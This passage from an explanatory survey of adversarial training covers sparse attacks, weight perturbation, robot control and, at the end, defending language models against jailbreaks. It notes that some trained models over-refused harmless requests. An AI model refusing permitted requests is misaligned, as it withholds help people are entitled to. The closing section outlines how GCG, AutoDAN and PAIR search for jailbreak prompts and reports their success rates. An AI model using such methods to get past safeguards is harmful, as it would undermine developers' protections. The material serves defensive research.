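To detect this, they measure how much further the loss could rise, according to the gradient at the attack's end point:

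max over allowed x′ of (x′ − xₖ)ᵀ ∇ℓ(xₖ)

where xₖ is the image after k attack steps. The value is zero if the attack has reached a peak or a corner of the allowed range where every available move would lower the loss. On the curve d − d²/8, it is 0 at the peak, d = 4. At d = 8 the slope is −1, and moving all the way back to −8 would promise a rise of 16, so the value is 16. A sudden increase during training signals masking. Some runs recovered without help, and the researchers suggest adding random noise to the training images whenever the value passes a threshold.

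### Sparse attacks

So far the attacker could change every pixel a little. Under an ℓ0 limit, the attacker may change only a few pixels but may set them to any colour. Such attacks are harder to train against, because the search must cover both which pixels to change and how to change them. A CIFAR-10 image has more than 10⁴¹ possible sets of 20 pixels. Small steps cannot easily move from one set to another, because a change halfway between two sets can alter as many as 40 pixels, which exceeds the limit.

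Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025), in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, measured what happens when training uses one step of a sparse version of PGD instead of 20. They tested the networks with Sparse-AutoAttack, a combination of strong sparse attacks, allowing changes to 20 pixels:

| Training loss | One step | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 0.0% | 36.2% |
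| TRADES | 31.0% | 61.7% |

Random starts, which help under an ℓ∞ limit, did not prevent the collapse here. With small ℓ∞ changes, a collapsed network often fails on a weaker version of the training attack, so adjusting the step size helps. Zhong and colleagues tested weaker attacks with sparse changes by keeping the pixels chosen by the one-step attack and scaling down the change in colour. One collapsed network classified 77.5% of clean images correctly, 90.4% under the full one-step attack and at least 69.1% at intermediate strengths. Sparse-AutoAttack still reduced its accuracy to zero, because the one-step attack had chosen the wrong pixels and changing its strength could not correct that.

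Training on changes to more pixels covers more locations but lowers clean accuracy. With 120 pixels, clean accuracy fell to 32.5% and robust accuracy stayed at zero.

### Why the sparse loss is rougher

The roughness in this case concerns how the worst-case loss varies with the network's weights. When the weights change slightly, the most damaging set of pixels can switch to an entirely different one, and the gradient used to update the weights then jumps. Zhong and colleagues bound the difference between the gradients at two settings of the weights, θ₁ and θ₂:

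‖gradient at θ₁ − gradient at θ₂‖ ≤ A · ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ + B

B = C · ‖δ₁ − δ₂‖ + 4D

Here δ₁ and δ₂ are the worst changes to the image at θ₁ and θ₂. A, C and D are constants that describe how smoothly the network's outputs depend on its weights and inputs. The first term vanishes as θ₁ and θ₂ approach each other, but B remains, so the bound allows the gradient to jump.

B grows with the distance between the two attacks, which can be much larger under an ℓ0 limit. On a CIFAR-10 image, two attacks within an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 can be at most about 3.5 apart in Euclidean distance, while two sparse attacks that change separate sets of 120 pixels can be about 27 apart.

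Direct measurements support the claim that the loss is rough, which a large upper bound alone does not prove. The loss curved more sharply with respect to the weights under sparse attacks than under ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞ attacks, even when the attacker could change only one pixel.

### Soft labels and the clean term

Zhong and colleagues smooth this loss in two ways. The first replaces the hard label, which puts all the target probability on one class, with a soft label that spreads some of it over the others. This makes the loss depend less on the probability of any one class. They prove that soft labels can only lower their bound on how fast the loss changes with the weights.

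The second mixes the loss on the clean image with the loss on the attacked one, giving the attacked one a weight α between 0 and 1. The clean part has no worst-case change that can switch, so B falls to

α · C · ‖δ₁ − δ₂‖ + 2(1 + α) · D

With α = 0.5, the part that depends on the attack halves and 4D becomes 3D, but training puts less weight on resisting the attack.

TRADES does both. It includes a clean term, and its divergence term uses the network's output on the clean image as a soft label for the attacked one. Self-adaptive training, an existing technique, supplies another kind of soft label by gradually blending each image's original label with the network's own past predictions. The group also borrowed the unclipped noise of N-FGSM. All of these results use one attack step:

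| Training loss | Alone | With noise | With self-adaptive labels | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 0.0% | 0.3% | 29.3% | 43.8% |
| Clean and attacked loss mixed | 2.6% | 17.5% | 30.3% | 39.2% |
| TRADES, attack raises cross-entropy | 31.0% | 46.9% | 61.4% | 63.0% |
| TRADES, attack raises divergence | 55.4% | 55.9% | 59.4% | 62.6% |

Mixing in the clean loss alone achieves very little, while soft labels raise ordinary adversarial training from zero to 29.3%. But smoothing cannot explain all of the results, because the two TRADES versions minimise the same loss and differ only in how they choose the attacked images. Without the additions they are 24.4 points apart, so a better choice of attack helped almost as much as self-adaptive labels.

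The best combination, Fast-LS-ℓ0, reached 63.0% robust accuracy after 50 minutes of training. TRADES with 20 steps and the same additions reached 65.5% in 5 hours 22 minutes. Fast-LS-ℓ0 was more robust than plain 20-step TRADES, which reached 61.7%, but less accurate on clean inputs (82.5% compared with 89.8%).

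## Smoothing the loss over the weights: adversarial weight perturbation

A network can resist attacks on its training images but fail against attacks on images it has not seen. TRADES and local linearity regularisation smooth the loss around each image, which helps the attack search come close to the worst case. Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) targets the gap in robustness between training and test images, and leaves the attack search unchanged.

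### Robust accuracy peaks and then falls

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated Mądry's CIFAR-10 experiment at ε = 8/255 and measured accuracy under ten-step PGD throughout training. They lowered the learning rate at epochs 100 and 150. Robust accuracy on test images peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first reduction, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, while robust accuracy on training images kept rising. They named this robust overfitting. It is slower than catastrophic overfitting, and the network keeps much of its robustness.

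Ordinary training rarely has this problem, so developers usually train for as long as they can. Under adversarial training, the group found the decline on every dataset they tried. Robust accuracy fell from 28.1% to 21.4% on CIFAR-100 and from 61.0% to 54.4% on SVHN. On ImageNet at ε = 4/255, training a publicly released network further lowered its robust accuracy from 37.3% to 14.5%. Wider networks were more robust but still declined after their peak, and smoother learning-rate schedules only lowered the peak. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports a much milder decline under a smaller attack, at ε = 2/255.

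The simplest remedy is early stopping, which keeps the weights from when robust accuracy peaked. Plain PGD training with early stopping reached 57.7% robust accuracy under the attack from the TRADES paper, compared with 56.6% for TRADES. When Rice and colleagues trained TRADES to the end, its robust accuracy fell from 55.9% to 49.4%. Much of its published lead over PGD training therefore came from stopping at the right time. Rice and colleagues concluded the same about virtually all the then-recent improvements to adversarial training.

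Using test images to choose the best checkpoint gives a method an unfair advantage, so the group held out 1,000 training images and used those to decide when to stop. A ResNet-18 chosen this way had 53.1% robust accuracy, almost the same as the 53.3% of its best checkpoint on the test images. Penalizing large weights, masking part of each image and blending pairs of images all did worse than early stopping when training ran to the end. Only early stopping combined with 500,000 extra images, labelled by another network, was clearly better than early stopping alone, at 59.8%.

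### Shifting the weights before each update

Early stopping gives up whatever the network could still learn after the peak. In *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, Wu, Xia and Wang (2020) looked for a way to keep training without widening the gap between robust accuracy on training and test images. They took networks from different points in a 200-epoch run, moved the weights in random directions and attacked the images again at each new position. This hardly changed the loss for networks from before the peak, but the loss rose more and more steeply for networks from later in the run. By the end, the network had 84% robust accuracy on training images and 43% on test images.

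Researchers call a region of the loss surface flat if small changes to the weights hardly affect the loss. Suppose training could settle in either of two valleys, one narrow and one wide. At a distance t from the bottom, the loss is 50t² in the narrow valley and 0.01 + 5t² in the wide one. Ordinary training favours the narrow valley because its minimum is lower. But test images give a slightly different loss surface. If both valleys are shifted by 0.1 on that surface, weights at the bottom of the narrow training valley have a test loss of 0.5, while those at the bottom of the wide one have a test loss of only 0.06.

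AWP makes training favour the wide valley by attacking the weights as well as the images:

min over θ of max over v of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ + v, x + δ, y) ]

with ‖vₗ‖ ≤ γ · ‖θₗ‖ for every layer l

Here v is the shift in the weights, θₗ and vₗ are the parts of θ and v that belong to layer l, and γ sets the largest relative shift. Each image has its own change δ, but all images share one v. In the example, a shift of 0.05 raises the loss to 0.125 in the narrow valley and 0.0225 in the wide one, so the wide valley now has the lower worst-case loss.

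For each batch, the method works as follows:

1. Attack every image with ten-step PGD at the current weights.
2. Hold the altered images fixed and shift each layer's weights in the direction that raises the average loss, up to the layer's limit.
3. Compute the gradient for the weights again at this shifted position and take a normal training step.
4. Subtract the shift.

The training step updates the original weights using a gradient computed at nearby weights where the loss is higher. With γ = 0.005, the perturbation can shift a layer whose weights have norm 10 by at most 0.05. The limit is proportional to the layer's norm because many networks compute exactly the same function if one layer's weights are ten times larger and the next layer's ten times smaller. A fixed limit would treat those two versions differently.

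The direction of the shift matters. Random shifts needed a limit 200 times larger than AWP's (γ = 1 instead of 0.005) to flatten the loss as much. Shifts that large made the network hard to train and lowered its robust accuracy.

### What the weight step adds

Wu and colleagues added AWP to several methods on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255:

| Training | Clean, without AWP | Clean, with AWP | AutoAttack, without AWP | AutoAttack, with AWP |
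|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 86.07% | 85.57% | 52.60% | 54.04% |
| TRADES | 84.65% | 85.36% | 53.08% | 56.17% |
| TRADES with extra unlabelled images | 89.69% | 88.25% | 59.53% | 60.05% |

RobustBench lists TRADES with AWP at 56.17% robust accuracy without extra data and 60.04% with extra data. The 53.08% baseline is the leaderboard score of the original TRADES network, so its comparison with the 56.17% result is not fully controlled, but the gain under 20-step PGD was similar, from 56.33% to 59.27%.

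AWP added only about half a point when training already used extra images. This makes sense if AWP mainly narrows the gap between performance on training and test data, because extra images do that too. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021) found that 500,000 extra images eliminated robust overfitting.

On a ResNet-18, AWP raised peak robust accuracy under 20-step PGD by 2.6 points, from 52.79% to 55.39%, and robust accuracy at the end of training by 10.3 points, from 44.44% to 54.73%. *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) attributes the gain mainly to a reduction in robust overfitting, which fits these results, and reports that large weight shifts lower the peak. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, γ worked well between 0.001 and 0.005. At 0.02 the loss was flatter and the gap between training and test robust accuracy was smaller, but both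 accuracies fell.

AWP increased training time by about 8%, close to the increase expected from adding one pass to the eleven in ten-step PGD training. *GRAPE* (2026) still treats AWP as a representative way to stabilise adversarial training through the weights.

### Averaging the weights

Weight averaging uses the running average of the weights as the finished network and needs no extra gradient calculations. Pan used the same average to repair sudden collapse. *Adversarial Training with Stochastic Weight Average* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) proposed averaging as a substitute for training several networks and combining their answers, because it takes less computation. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) found that averaging raised robust accuracy and held it there for about 25 epochs, so the exact stopping point matters less.

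But averaging doesn't prevent the decline. *MEAT* (2024) reports that robust accuracy then falls as fast as without averaging, because late in training the average consists of networks that have all overfitted. *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021) hypothesizes that averaging works better once something else has reduced the overfitting.

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, compared averaging with AWP and other methods on CIFAR-10. They measured accuracy under AutoAttack on 1,000 test images, and flatness by how much the loss on attacked images rose when they shifted the weights. The random shifts could be up to half the norm of each layer, while the worst-case shifts, which a search selected, could be at most 0.075% of it. A smaller rise means a flatter loss. The flatness figures are for the networks at the end of training:

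| Training | Final accuracy | With early stopping | Rise, random shifts | Rise, worst-case shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 37.2% | 45.4% | 1.21 | 6.48 |
| Label smoothing | 38.8% | 46.0% | 0.65 | 2.72 |
| Weight averaging | 40.0% | 47.0% | 1.28 | 5.98 |
| Entropy-SGD | 41.4% | 43.1% | 0.28 | 1.80 |
| TRADES | 43.3% | 46.6% | 0.57 | 2.25 |
| AWP | 45.7% | 46.4% | 0.35 | 2.68 |
| Extra unlabelled images | 51.1% | 51.1% | 0.32 | 1.20 |

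AWP beat averaging by 5.7 points without early stopping, but averaging was 0.6 points ahead when both used it, a difference too small to be meaningful on 1,000 images. A developer who already uses early stopping may therefore gain as much from averaging as from AWP, with less computation. Early stopping still improved AWP by 0.7 points, so AWP reduces robust overfitting but doesn't quite eliminate it.

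### Does flatness cause robustness?

Earlier papers said that weight averaging works because it finds flatter regions. The table gives little support for this explanation. Averaging improved final accuracy by 2.8 points, but random shifts raised the loss slightly more than they did after plain PGD training.

Across all the networks they trained, Stutz and colleagues found a strong correlation (0.85) between flatness under random weight shifts and the loss on attacked test images. For worst-case shifts the correlation was only 0.54, which is surprising because AWP trains against those shifts. They caution that the worst-case measure is harder to compare between methods.

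Flatness is less closely related to accuracy than to loss. Entropy-SGD, an optimiser designed to find flat regions, produced the flattest network in the table under random shifts, yet its final accuracy was 4.3 points below AWP's. Label smoothing nearly halved the rise in loss but improved accuracy by only 1.6 points. It discourages confident answers, which lowers the loss on misclassified images without correcting them. Some of the 0.85 correlation may therefore reflect how confident the networks were rather than how often an attack fooled them.

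Wu and colleagues also warn that a flatter network is not always more robust. Robust accuracy on test images equals robust accuracy on training images minus the gap between the two, and they link flatness only to the gap. Early stopping produced the flattest network in their comparison of methods, but not the most robust one, because that network had reached only about 60% robust accuracy on its training images.

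A more direct test is to shift the weights without attacking the images, as sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) does. Zhang, He and colleagues (2024), in *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training*, measured the result under AutoAttack. SAM raised robust accuracy from 3.4% to 25.4%, while two kinds of adversarial training reached 52.4% and 57.5%. The attack was weak, with an ℓ2 limit of 32/255, a quarter of the limit Rice and colleagues used on CIFAR-10. But SAM kept a clean accuracy of 78.7%, compared with 58.3% and 64.2% for the adversarially trained networks.

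They also analysed data with one strong clue and many weak ones, as in the earlier example of accuracy conflicting with robustness. If each weak clue averages 0.1, adversarial training with input changes of up to 0.05 doubles the classifier's relative reliance on the strong clue. By their approximation, SAM with weight shifts of up to 0.05 increases that reliance by less than 0.2%. Training on shifted weights alone can produce some robustness, but is a poor substitute for training on attacked images.

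Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, changed flatness without any retraining. They took ordinarily trained networks and multiplied the last layer's weights by a constant. This leaves the top-scoring class the same for every image, so it cannot change which attacked images the network gets wrong. But it does make the network more confident, and their measure of sharpness depends on confidence:

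sharpness = ‖W‖² · ‖h‖² · Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)

W is the last layer's weights, h is the input to that layer, and pⱼ is the probability of class j. If two classes' scores differ by 1, multiplying W by 10 raises the first factor a hundredfold, but it also raises the top probability from 0.73 to 0.99995, and sharpness falls by about 98% overall. In the experiments, the loss around such images stayed almost constant for some distance and then rose sharply.

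The researchers also measured sharpness along the path of a ten-step PGD attack. It rose as the image approached the decision boundary, then dropped almost to zero on the other side, where the network was confident in a wrong answer. A flat loss around an input therefore doesn't show that the answer is correct. These experiments used the last layer of networks without adversarial training, so they don't show that the flatness AWP produces is useless. AWP limits the loss on attacked images with their correct labels, which is high when the network is confidently wrong.

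Walter and colleagues derived a bound on how much the loss can rise close to an image, based on flatness, but Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, found an error in it. The derivation leaves out the gradients for individual examples, which can be nonzero at the end of training even when their average is zero. Opazo's counterexample has three identical inputs, two labelled 1 and one labelled 0. The best classifier gives label 1 a probability of 2/3, and the three gradients cancel. Moving an input from 1 to 0.99 raises the loss for label 1 by 0.00232, more than 210 times the bound. Opazo repaired the bound by restoring the individual gradient.

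Another flaw in the sharpness measure is that adding the same vector to the last layer's weights for every class can make it arbitrarily large without changing any probabilities. AWP's relative limit corrects for rescaling a layer but not for this change. If the addition increases the layer's norm, AWP may shift that layer's weights further.

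## Robots: when adversarial training made control less safe

Each mistake counts once in an image benchmark, but a robot acts on its network's outputs many times a second, and each action changes what it sees next. In *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021) measured how the loss of clean accuracy from adversarial training affects a physical robot. The robot drove best with an ordinarily trained network, even though an attack could make that network steer it into an obstacle.

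### A robot that follows its operator

The robot had four wheels, a camera and a LiDAR scanner, which measures distances with a laser. An operator switched it on and off with gestures, and while on, it had to face the operator and stay about a metre away. Two networks controlled the robot. The vision network, a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, classified camera images as "enable", "disable" or "idle". The follow network turned 541 laser distances into one of seven commands: stay, or move forwards or backwards, going straight, left or right.

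The researchers trained the vision network on FGSM attacks with ε = 1 and ε = 2 on the scale from 0 to 255, well below the usual 8. They then ran the robot through seven scenarios, including direct sunlight and an operator in a surgical mask, and counted the misread gestures that wrongly switched it on or off:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on attacked training images | Misread gestures |
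|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.4% | not applicable | 2 |
| ε = 1 | 92.8% | 52.0% | 2 |
| ε = 2 | 71.9% | 32.5% | 18 |

Training with ε = 1 did no harm on the robot, despite the lower clean accuracy. With ε = 2, the robot misread nine times as many gestures. This network lost 26 points of clean accuracy and still did no better under attack than guessing among the three classes, which would be right about a third of the time. The likely reason is that the researchers had only 1,825 training images and adjusted only the last few layers. Since the training failed to make the network robust, the ε = 2 result is limited evidence about the drawbacks of successful adversarial training.

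For the follow network, they replaced small perturbations with a rule: never drive forwards when something is within 20 cm of the front. They call the method safety-domain training. A safety domain D is a set of inputs that must all get an acceptable answer z, here any command that doesn't move the robot forwards. Training minimises

average of L(θ, x, y) + λ · average over D of [ max over x′ in D of L(θ, x′, z) ]

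The first average is the ordinary loss on the training data, and λ sets the weight of the rule. If each domain contains everything within ε of one training image, the second term is the usual adversarial training loss. The researchers computed an upper limit on the loss by tracking the lowest and highest values each unit in the network could take, instead of using PGD to search for the worst scan. A low enough limit proves that no scan in the domain produces a forward command.

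Level 1 of the rule covers scans in which three neighbouring laser readings are 20 cm or less, and level 2 needs only one such reading. At both levels, the other readings can be anything up to 3 metres. Level 3 raises that limit to 4 metres.

| Training | Validation accuracy | Scenarios completed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.7% | 7 of 7 |
| Level 1 | 76.8% | 5 of 7 |
| Level 2 | 73.4% | 4 of 7 |
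| Level 3 | 53.2% | 0 of 7 |

The researchers found a scan showing a large object 10 cm ahead for which the ordinary network output "forward". The other three networks were immune to such attacks, but the strictest one could not complete even the simplest scenario.

### New kinds of error

Lechner and colleagues sort a controller's errors by where they occur. A transient error is a single wrong output among correct ones, a conditional error affects one region of inputs, and a systematic error affects all inputs. A robot can often recover from a wrong output on one frame, but not from an error it repeats whenever it enters a narrow hallway.

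The 18 misread gestures were spread over all seven scenarios, and the researchers classed them as transient. The follow network's errors were conditional. At level 1 it failed to get around boxes and along a narrow hallway, and at level 2 it also failed to pass through a gate. At both levels it failed only while driving forwards, close to the border of the safety domains. Training against forward commands near obstacles had probably also affected the network's commands on scans where driving forwards was correct.

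The paper also proves that the expected loss is at least as high outside the safety domains as inside them, but the driving tests are much better evidence. The proof assumes that the average training loss is no lower than the worst loss allowed inside the domains, which is close to assuming the conclusion. It also doesn't show whether the loss outside was lower before the rule was added.

### Why ordinary errors weigh so much

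A robot that classifies ten images a second classifies 36,000 an hour. Even without an attacker, it gets 576 of them wrong at 98.4% accuracy and 2,592 wrong at 92.8%. *Safety in Embodied AI*, a survey by Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), describes how such perception errors carry through into a robot's plans and movements. *RobustVLA*, by Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), notes that errors can also compound, because one wrong movement can take a robot into situations missing from its training data. If the robot learned from fixed recordings, the accumulated error can then grow with the square of the task's length.

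So if attacks are rare, a small loss of clean accuracy can cause more failures than a large gain in robustness prevents. How rare they have to be depends on how much the training reduces accuracy, and that reduction might have become smaller since 2021.

### Do newer methods remove the problem?

Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, trained 456 models on three tasks. They tried larger networks, vision transformers (which process an image as a sequence of patches), smoother activation functions, stronger penalties on large weights, and adversarial weight perturbation (AWP).

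In the first task, a network steered a simulated car from camera images. Each network made 400 drives at each value of ε, half in the summer and winter conditions of the training data and half in autumn or at night. Most of the ordinarily trained networks stayed on the road in all 200 summer and winter drives. At the larger values of ε, no network drove safely. Larger networks and transformers did best, but adversarial training made every design worse in unfamiliar conditions, especially in autumn. This counts against the hope that resistance to deliberate attacks carries over to unusual natural inputs.

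Making the laser-guided follower's network almost 16 times larger raised its validation accuracy under the safety rule to at most 78.7%, below the 80% the group considered necessary for acceptable driving. The ordinary network of that size reached 85.2%.

The gesture task gave more encouraging results. This time the researchers trained all the layers, and they collected 459 new images to measure clean accuracy. The attack took several FGSM steps with ε = 8:

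| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 93.5% | 2.3% |
| ResNet-50 | ε = 2 | 76.0% | 55.3% |
| Small transformer | Ordinary | 94.1% | 0.8% |
| Large transformer | Ordinary | 85.9% | 20.8% |
| Large transformer | ε = 8 with AWP | 88.9% | 89.7% |

Lechner and colleagues concluded that the harm to clean accuracy still outweighs the benefits by an order of magnitude. The large transformer doesn't fit that conclusion well. Adversarial training with AWP raised its robust accuracy by 69 points without lowering its clean accuracy, which rose 3 points, within the variation between runs. The only loss is 5.2 points of clean accuracy when it is compared with the small transformer, the best of the ordinary networks.

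### Where the balance turns

As with the CIFAR-10 classifiers on RobustBench, these figures allow a rough estimate of how common attacks must be before adversarial training pays off. If a is the share of inputs that an attacker alters, then

failure rate = (1 − a) · (1 − clean accuracy) + a · (1 − robust accuracy)

For the ordinary ResNet-50 with 1% of inputs attacked, this is 0.99 × 6.5% + 0.01 × 97.7% ≈ 7.4%, or 741 failures per 10,000 inputs. The same sum for other attack rates and networks gives these failures per 10,000 inputs:

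| Share attacked | ResNet-50, ordinary | ResNet-50, ε = 2 | Small transformer, ordinary | Large transformer, AWP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 659 | 2,402 | 599 | 1,110 |
| 1% | 741 | 2,421 | 683 | 1,109 |
| 10% | 1,562 | 2,607 | 1,523 | 1,102 |

The adversarially trained ResNet-50 is more accurate overall only when attackers alter more than about 25% of inputs. The threshold is about 5.5% for the large transformer compared with the small ordinary one. Both thresholds are approximate, because the group measured robust accuracy on validation images and clean accuracy on the newly collected ones.

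Counting every failure equally also biases the comparison towards ordinary training, because an attacker can choose when the robot fails and how, such as making it drive at a person instead of stopping for no reason. If a failure under attack does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary one, the thresholds fall to about 0.33% and 0.06%. Attacks are also unevenly spread over time. At ten decisions a second, someone who controls the camera image for a minute controls 600 consecutive decisions, and a robot that can tolerate one bad frame may not tolerate that many. For a robot in a locked warehouse, the attack rate may well be close to zero, and the best network by this calculation is then the one that is most accurate on ordinary inputs.

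### How far both kinds of network are from safety standards

Comparing two networks can show which is safer, but not whether either is safe enough. *Safety-critical computer vision* (Meyers, Löfstedt and Elmroth, 2023) uses a fixed limit taken from international standards for electrical and automotive systems, which sort systems into safety integrity levels by how often they may fail. Converted from hours to seconds, the limit is 10⁻⁹ failures per second where lives are at stake, or one failure in about 32 years. For the highest level in continuous operation, their conversion gives a stricter range of 10⁻¹³ to 10⁻¹² failures per second.

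They attacked a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and a small digit classifier, each with a range of defences, and measured the failure rate as wrong answers per second of classification time. They treat the rate under attack as an upper bound on the failures that dust, lens flare or a faulty sensor might cause. That rate was roughly 0.1 failures per second on digits and 100 on CIFAR-10, compared with about 10⁻⁴ for unaltered images. Every configuration far exceeded the limit.

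The measure has flaws. Meyers and colleagues acknowledge that a faster processor raises the failure rate, because the measure divides by processing time. Their figure of 10⁻⁴ appears to count errors per image instead of per second, since they derive it from an accuracy of 99.96%. And a misclassified image does not necessarily cause an accident. But correcting for all this would hardly change the conclusion. A robot that classifies ten images a second and treats each error as a failure would be allowed one error in ten billion images. The best gesture network in the 2022 tests misclassified one in 17 even without an attack. Choosing between ordinary and adversarial training changes the error rate by a factor of two or three, which is negligible compared with that gap.

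### Robots that adversarial training has helped

More recent work has had better results by attacking the robot with disturbances it might actually meet. In *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning, in which a controller practises in simulation and learns whatever earns it the most reward. A second network learned to topple the robot by distorting its sensor readings and motor commands. This network was penalised for every attack step, so it learned to attack only at vulnerable moments, such as when the robot approached a staircase. Training alternated between the two networks.

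The group compared this with domain randomisation, which draws disturbances at random from the same range. On a real Unitree G1 humanoid, with 20 attempts per terrain, the results were:

| Terrain | Random disturbances | Learned attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 55% | 90% |
| Stairs | 45% | 85% |
| Gravel | 70% | 90% |
| Sand | 70% | 90% |
| Grass | 80% | 95% |

The difference on grass is only three attempts and could be chance, but the larger differences on slopes and stairs probably aren't. In simulation without disturbances, the adversarially trained controller also followed speed commands slightly more accurately. But training against an attacker that struck at every step made the robot overcautious, and it performed worse without disturbances than the robot trained with random ones.

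Maslennikov, Zaliaev and colleagues (2025), in *Robust RL Control for Bipedal Locomotion with Closed Kinematic Chains*, alternated training in a similar way for a 70 cm two-legged robot. In simulation, its success rate rose from 12% to 73% under the strongest random changes to its speed commands and fell from 100% to 98% under the weakest. In a ten-second test with steady pushes, the average time before a fall rose from 8.48 to 9.71 seconds.

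Practising under attack lets these controllers learn how to recover after a stumble. Lechner's follow network couldn't practise recovering, because it learned from 2,705 fixed scans. But practice in simulation can't be the whole explanation, since adversarial training has also helped robots that learn from recordings. Guo and colleagues trained vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. They used PGD to find the most damaging small changes to the recorded movements and camera images, and kept the ordinary loss alongside the worst-case one, as TRADES does. A bandit method chose among other input disturbances. In simulation, average success under 17 kinds of disturbance rose from 62.6% to 76.6%, while undisturbed success fell only slightly, from 96.0% to 95.5%. Training on randomly chosen input disturbances gave 61.8%, so the gain depended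 on searching for harmful ones. However, most of the 17 test disturbances were noise, blur or rewording rather than attacks on the finished model.

On a real arm trained with 100 demonstrations of one task, success under disturbance was 95.0%, compared with 65.0% for the ordinary model.

*Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka, 2026) shows that such training can still introduce a new error that a benchmark misses. In simulation, a well-chosen spotlight cut an ordinary model's success rate on one set of tasks from 89.4% to zero. Training with random changes to colour, brightness and sharpness raised the rate to 93.2% under the same attack. Watanabe and colleagues then had a real arm pick up either a red or a blue ball on command. In normal light, the ordinary model succeeded in 78.8% of trials and the model trained with random changes succeeded in 48.8%. About 90% of the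 second model's failures involved the wrong ball, because it had learned to ignore colour.

Leaving hue out of the training changes raised the success rate to 95.0% in normal light and 88.8% under the spotlight, where the ordinary model's rate was 21.3%. This method only approximates adversarial training, because it samples lighting changes at random instead of searching for the worst one. The colour problem had not shown up in the simulated benchmark because its tasks rarely require a robot to tell identically shaped objects apart by colour.

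## Language models: training against changes to internal representations

Camera images and laser readings are lists of numbers, so an attack can change them by small amounts. A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, so an attack on the text can only change whole tokens. In 2024, several research groups avoided this limit by attacking the numbers that a model computes from the text.

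Training against changes to internal representations is meant to protect language models from jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give harmful help its developers trained it to refuse. The threat model is looser than for images because a jailbreak can be any text, and the model should give a safe answer however the attacker words the request.

### Why searching for a prompt is slow

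An attacker who can add 20 tokens to a request, each from a vocabulary of 32,000, has about 10⁹⁰ possible additions to choose from. PGD cannot search them directly, because a small step away from one token does not lead to another token. A widely used attack, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), uses the gradient to shortlist promising token swaps, runs the model on hundreds of candidates, keeps the best and repeats.

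R2D2, an early adversarial training method for language models, trained on GCG attacks. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) counted 2,570 passes through the model for each attacked prompt, even with R2D2's shortcuts. Their method needs 20. Training a second model to write the attacks is another way to reduce the computation, but their method uses continuous attacks instead of text.

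### Attacking the embeddings

A language model converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that it learned in training. Each layer in turn updates these lists, and the model predicts the next token from the result. Embeddings can vary continuously, so PGD works on them.

In continuous adversarial training (CAT), the attack adds a change δᵢ to the embedding of each token i in a harmful request x, with ‖δᵢ‖₂ ≤ ε. It takes ten gradient steps towards the change that makes one particular harmful answer, ŷ, most likely:

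δ* = argmax over δ of log p(ŷ | x + δ)

Training then adjusts the weights to minimise

average over harmful requests of [ log p(ŷ | x + δ*) − log p(y | x + δ*) ] − average over ordinary requests of log p(y | x)

Here y is the same short refusal for every harmful request and a helpful answer for ordinary requests. The bracketed term is the safety loss under the worst change the search found, and the last term preserves usefulness.

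Suppose that under attack the harmful answer has a probability of 0.2 and the refusal 0.1. The safety loss is ln 0.2 − ln 0.1 ≈ 0.69. If training changes these probabilities to 0.001 and 0.9, the loss falls to about −6.8. The loss has no lower limit, since each tenfold cut in the harmful answer's probability lowers it by another 2.3, even when that answer is already very unlikely. Xhonneux and colleagues noticed that models stopped answering harmless requests when training pushed this term too low, so they removed almost all the benefit of lowering it below a threshold.

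The second method, CAPO, has a built-in stopping point and doesn't need ordinary requests in its training data. It compares the odds of a refusal over the harmful answer under attack with the same odds in the original model without an attack. CAPO minimises (h − 1/(2β))², where h is the logarithm of the first odds divided by the second. With β = 0.25 the target for h is 2, so training aims to make the odds under attack e² ≈ 7.4 times the original model's odds without an attack.

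### Results in 2024

The group tested small open models on 40 harmful requests. Besides GCG, they used AutoDAN, which evolves readable prompts, and PAIR, in which another language model keeps rewriting the request. The table gives the share of requests for which each attack succeeded, a conversation score out of 10, and the share of 40 harmless requests that the model answered:

| Model and training | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | Conversation | Harmless answered |
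|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, original | 70% | 12.5% | 27.5% | 5.76 | 100% |
| Gemma-2B, CAT | 5% | 5% | 15% | 4.64 | 100% |
| Gemma-2B, CAPO | 17.5% | 5% | 12.5% | 4.58 | 100% |
| Phi-3-Mini, original | 25% | 12.5% | 40% | 8.14 | 97.5% |
| Phi-3-Mini, CAT | 5% | 2.5% | 40% | 7.39 | 65% |
| Phi-3-Mini, CAPO | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7.53 | 90% |
| Mistral-7B, original | 87.5% | 65% | 90% | 6.74 | 100% |
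| Mistral-7B, CAT | 17.5% | 0% | 77.5% | 5.81 | 100% |

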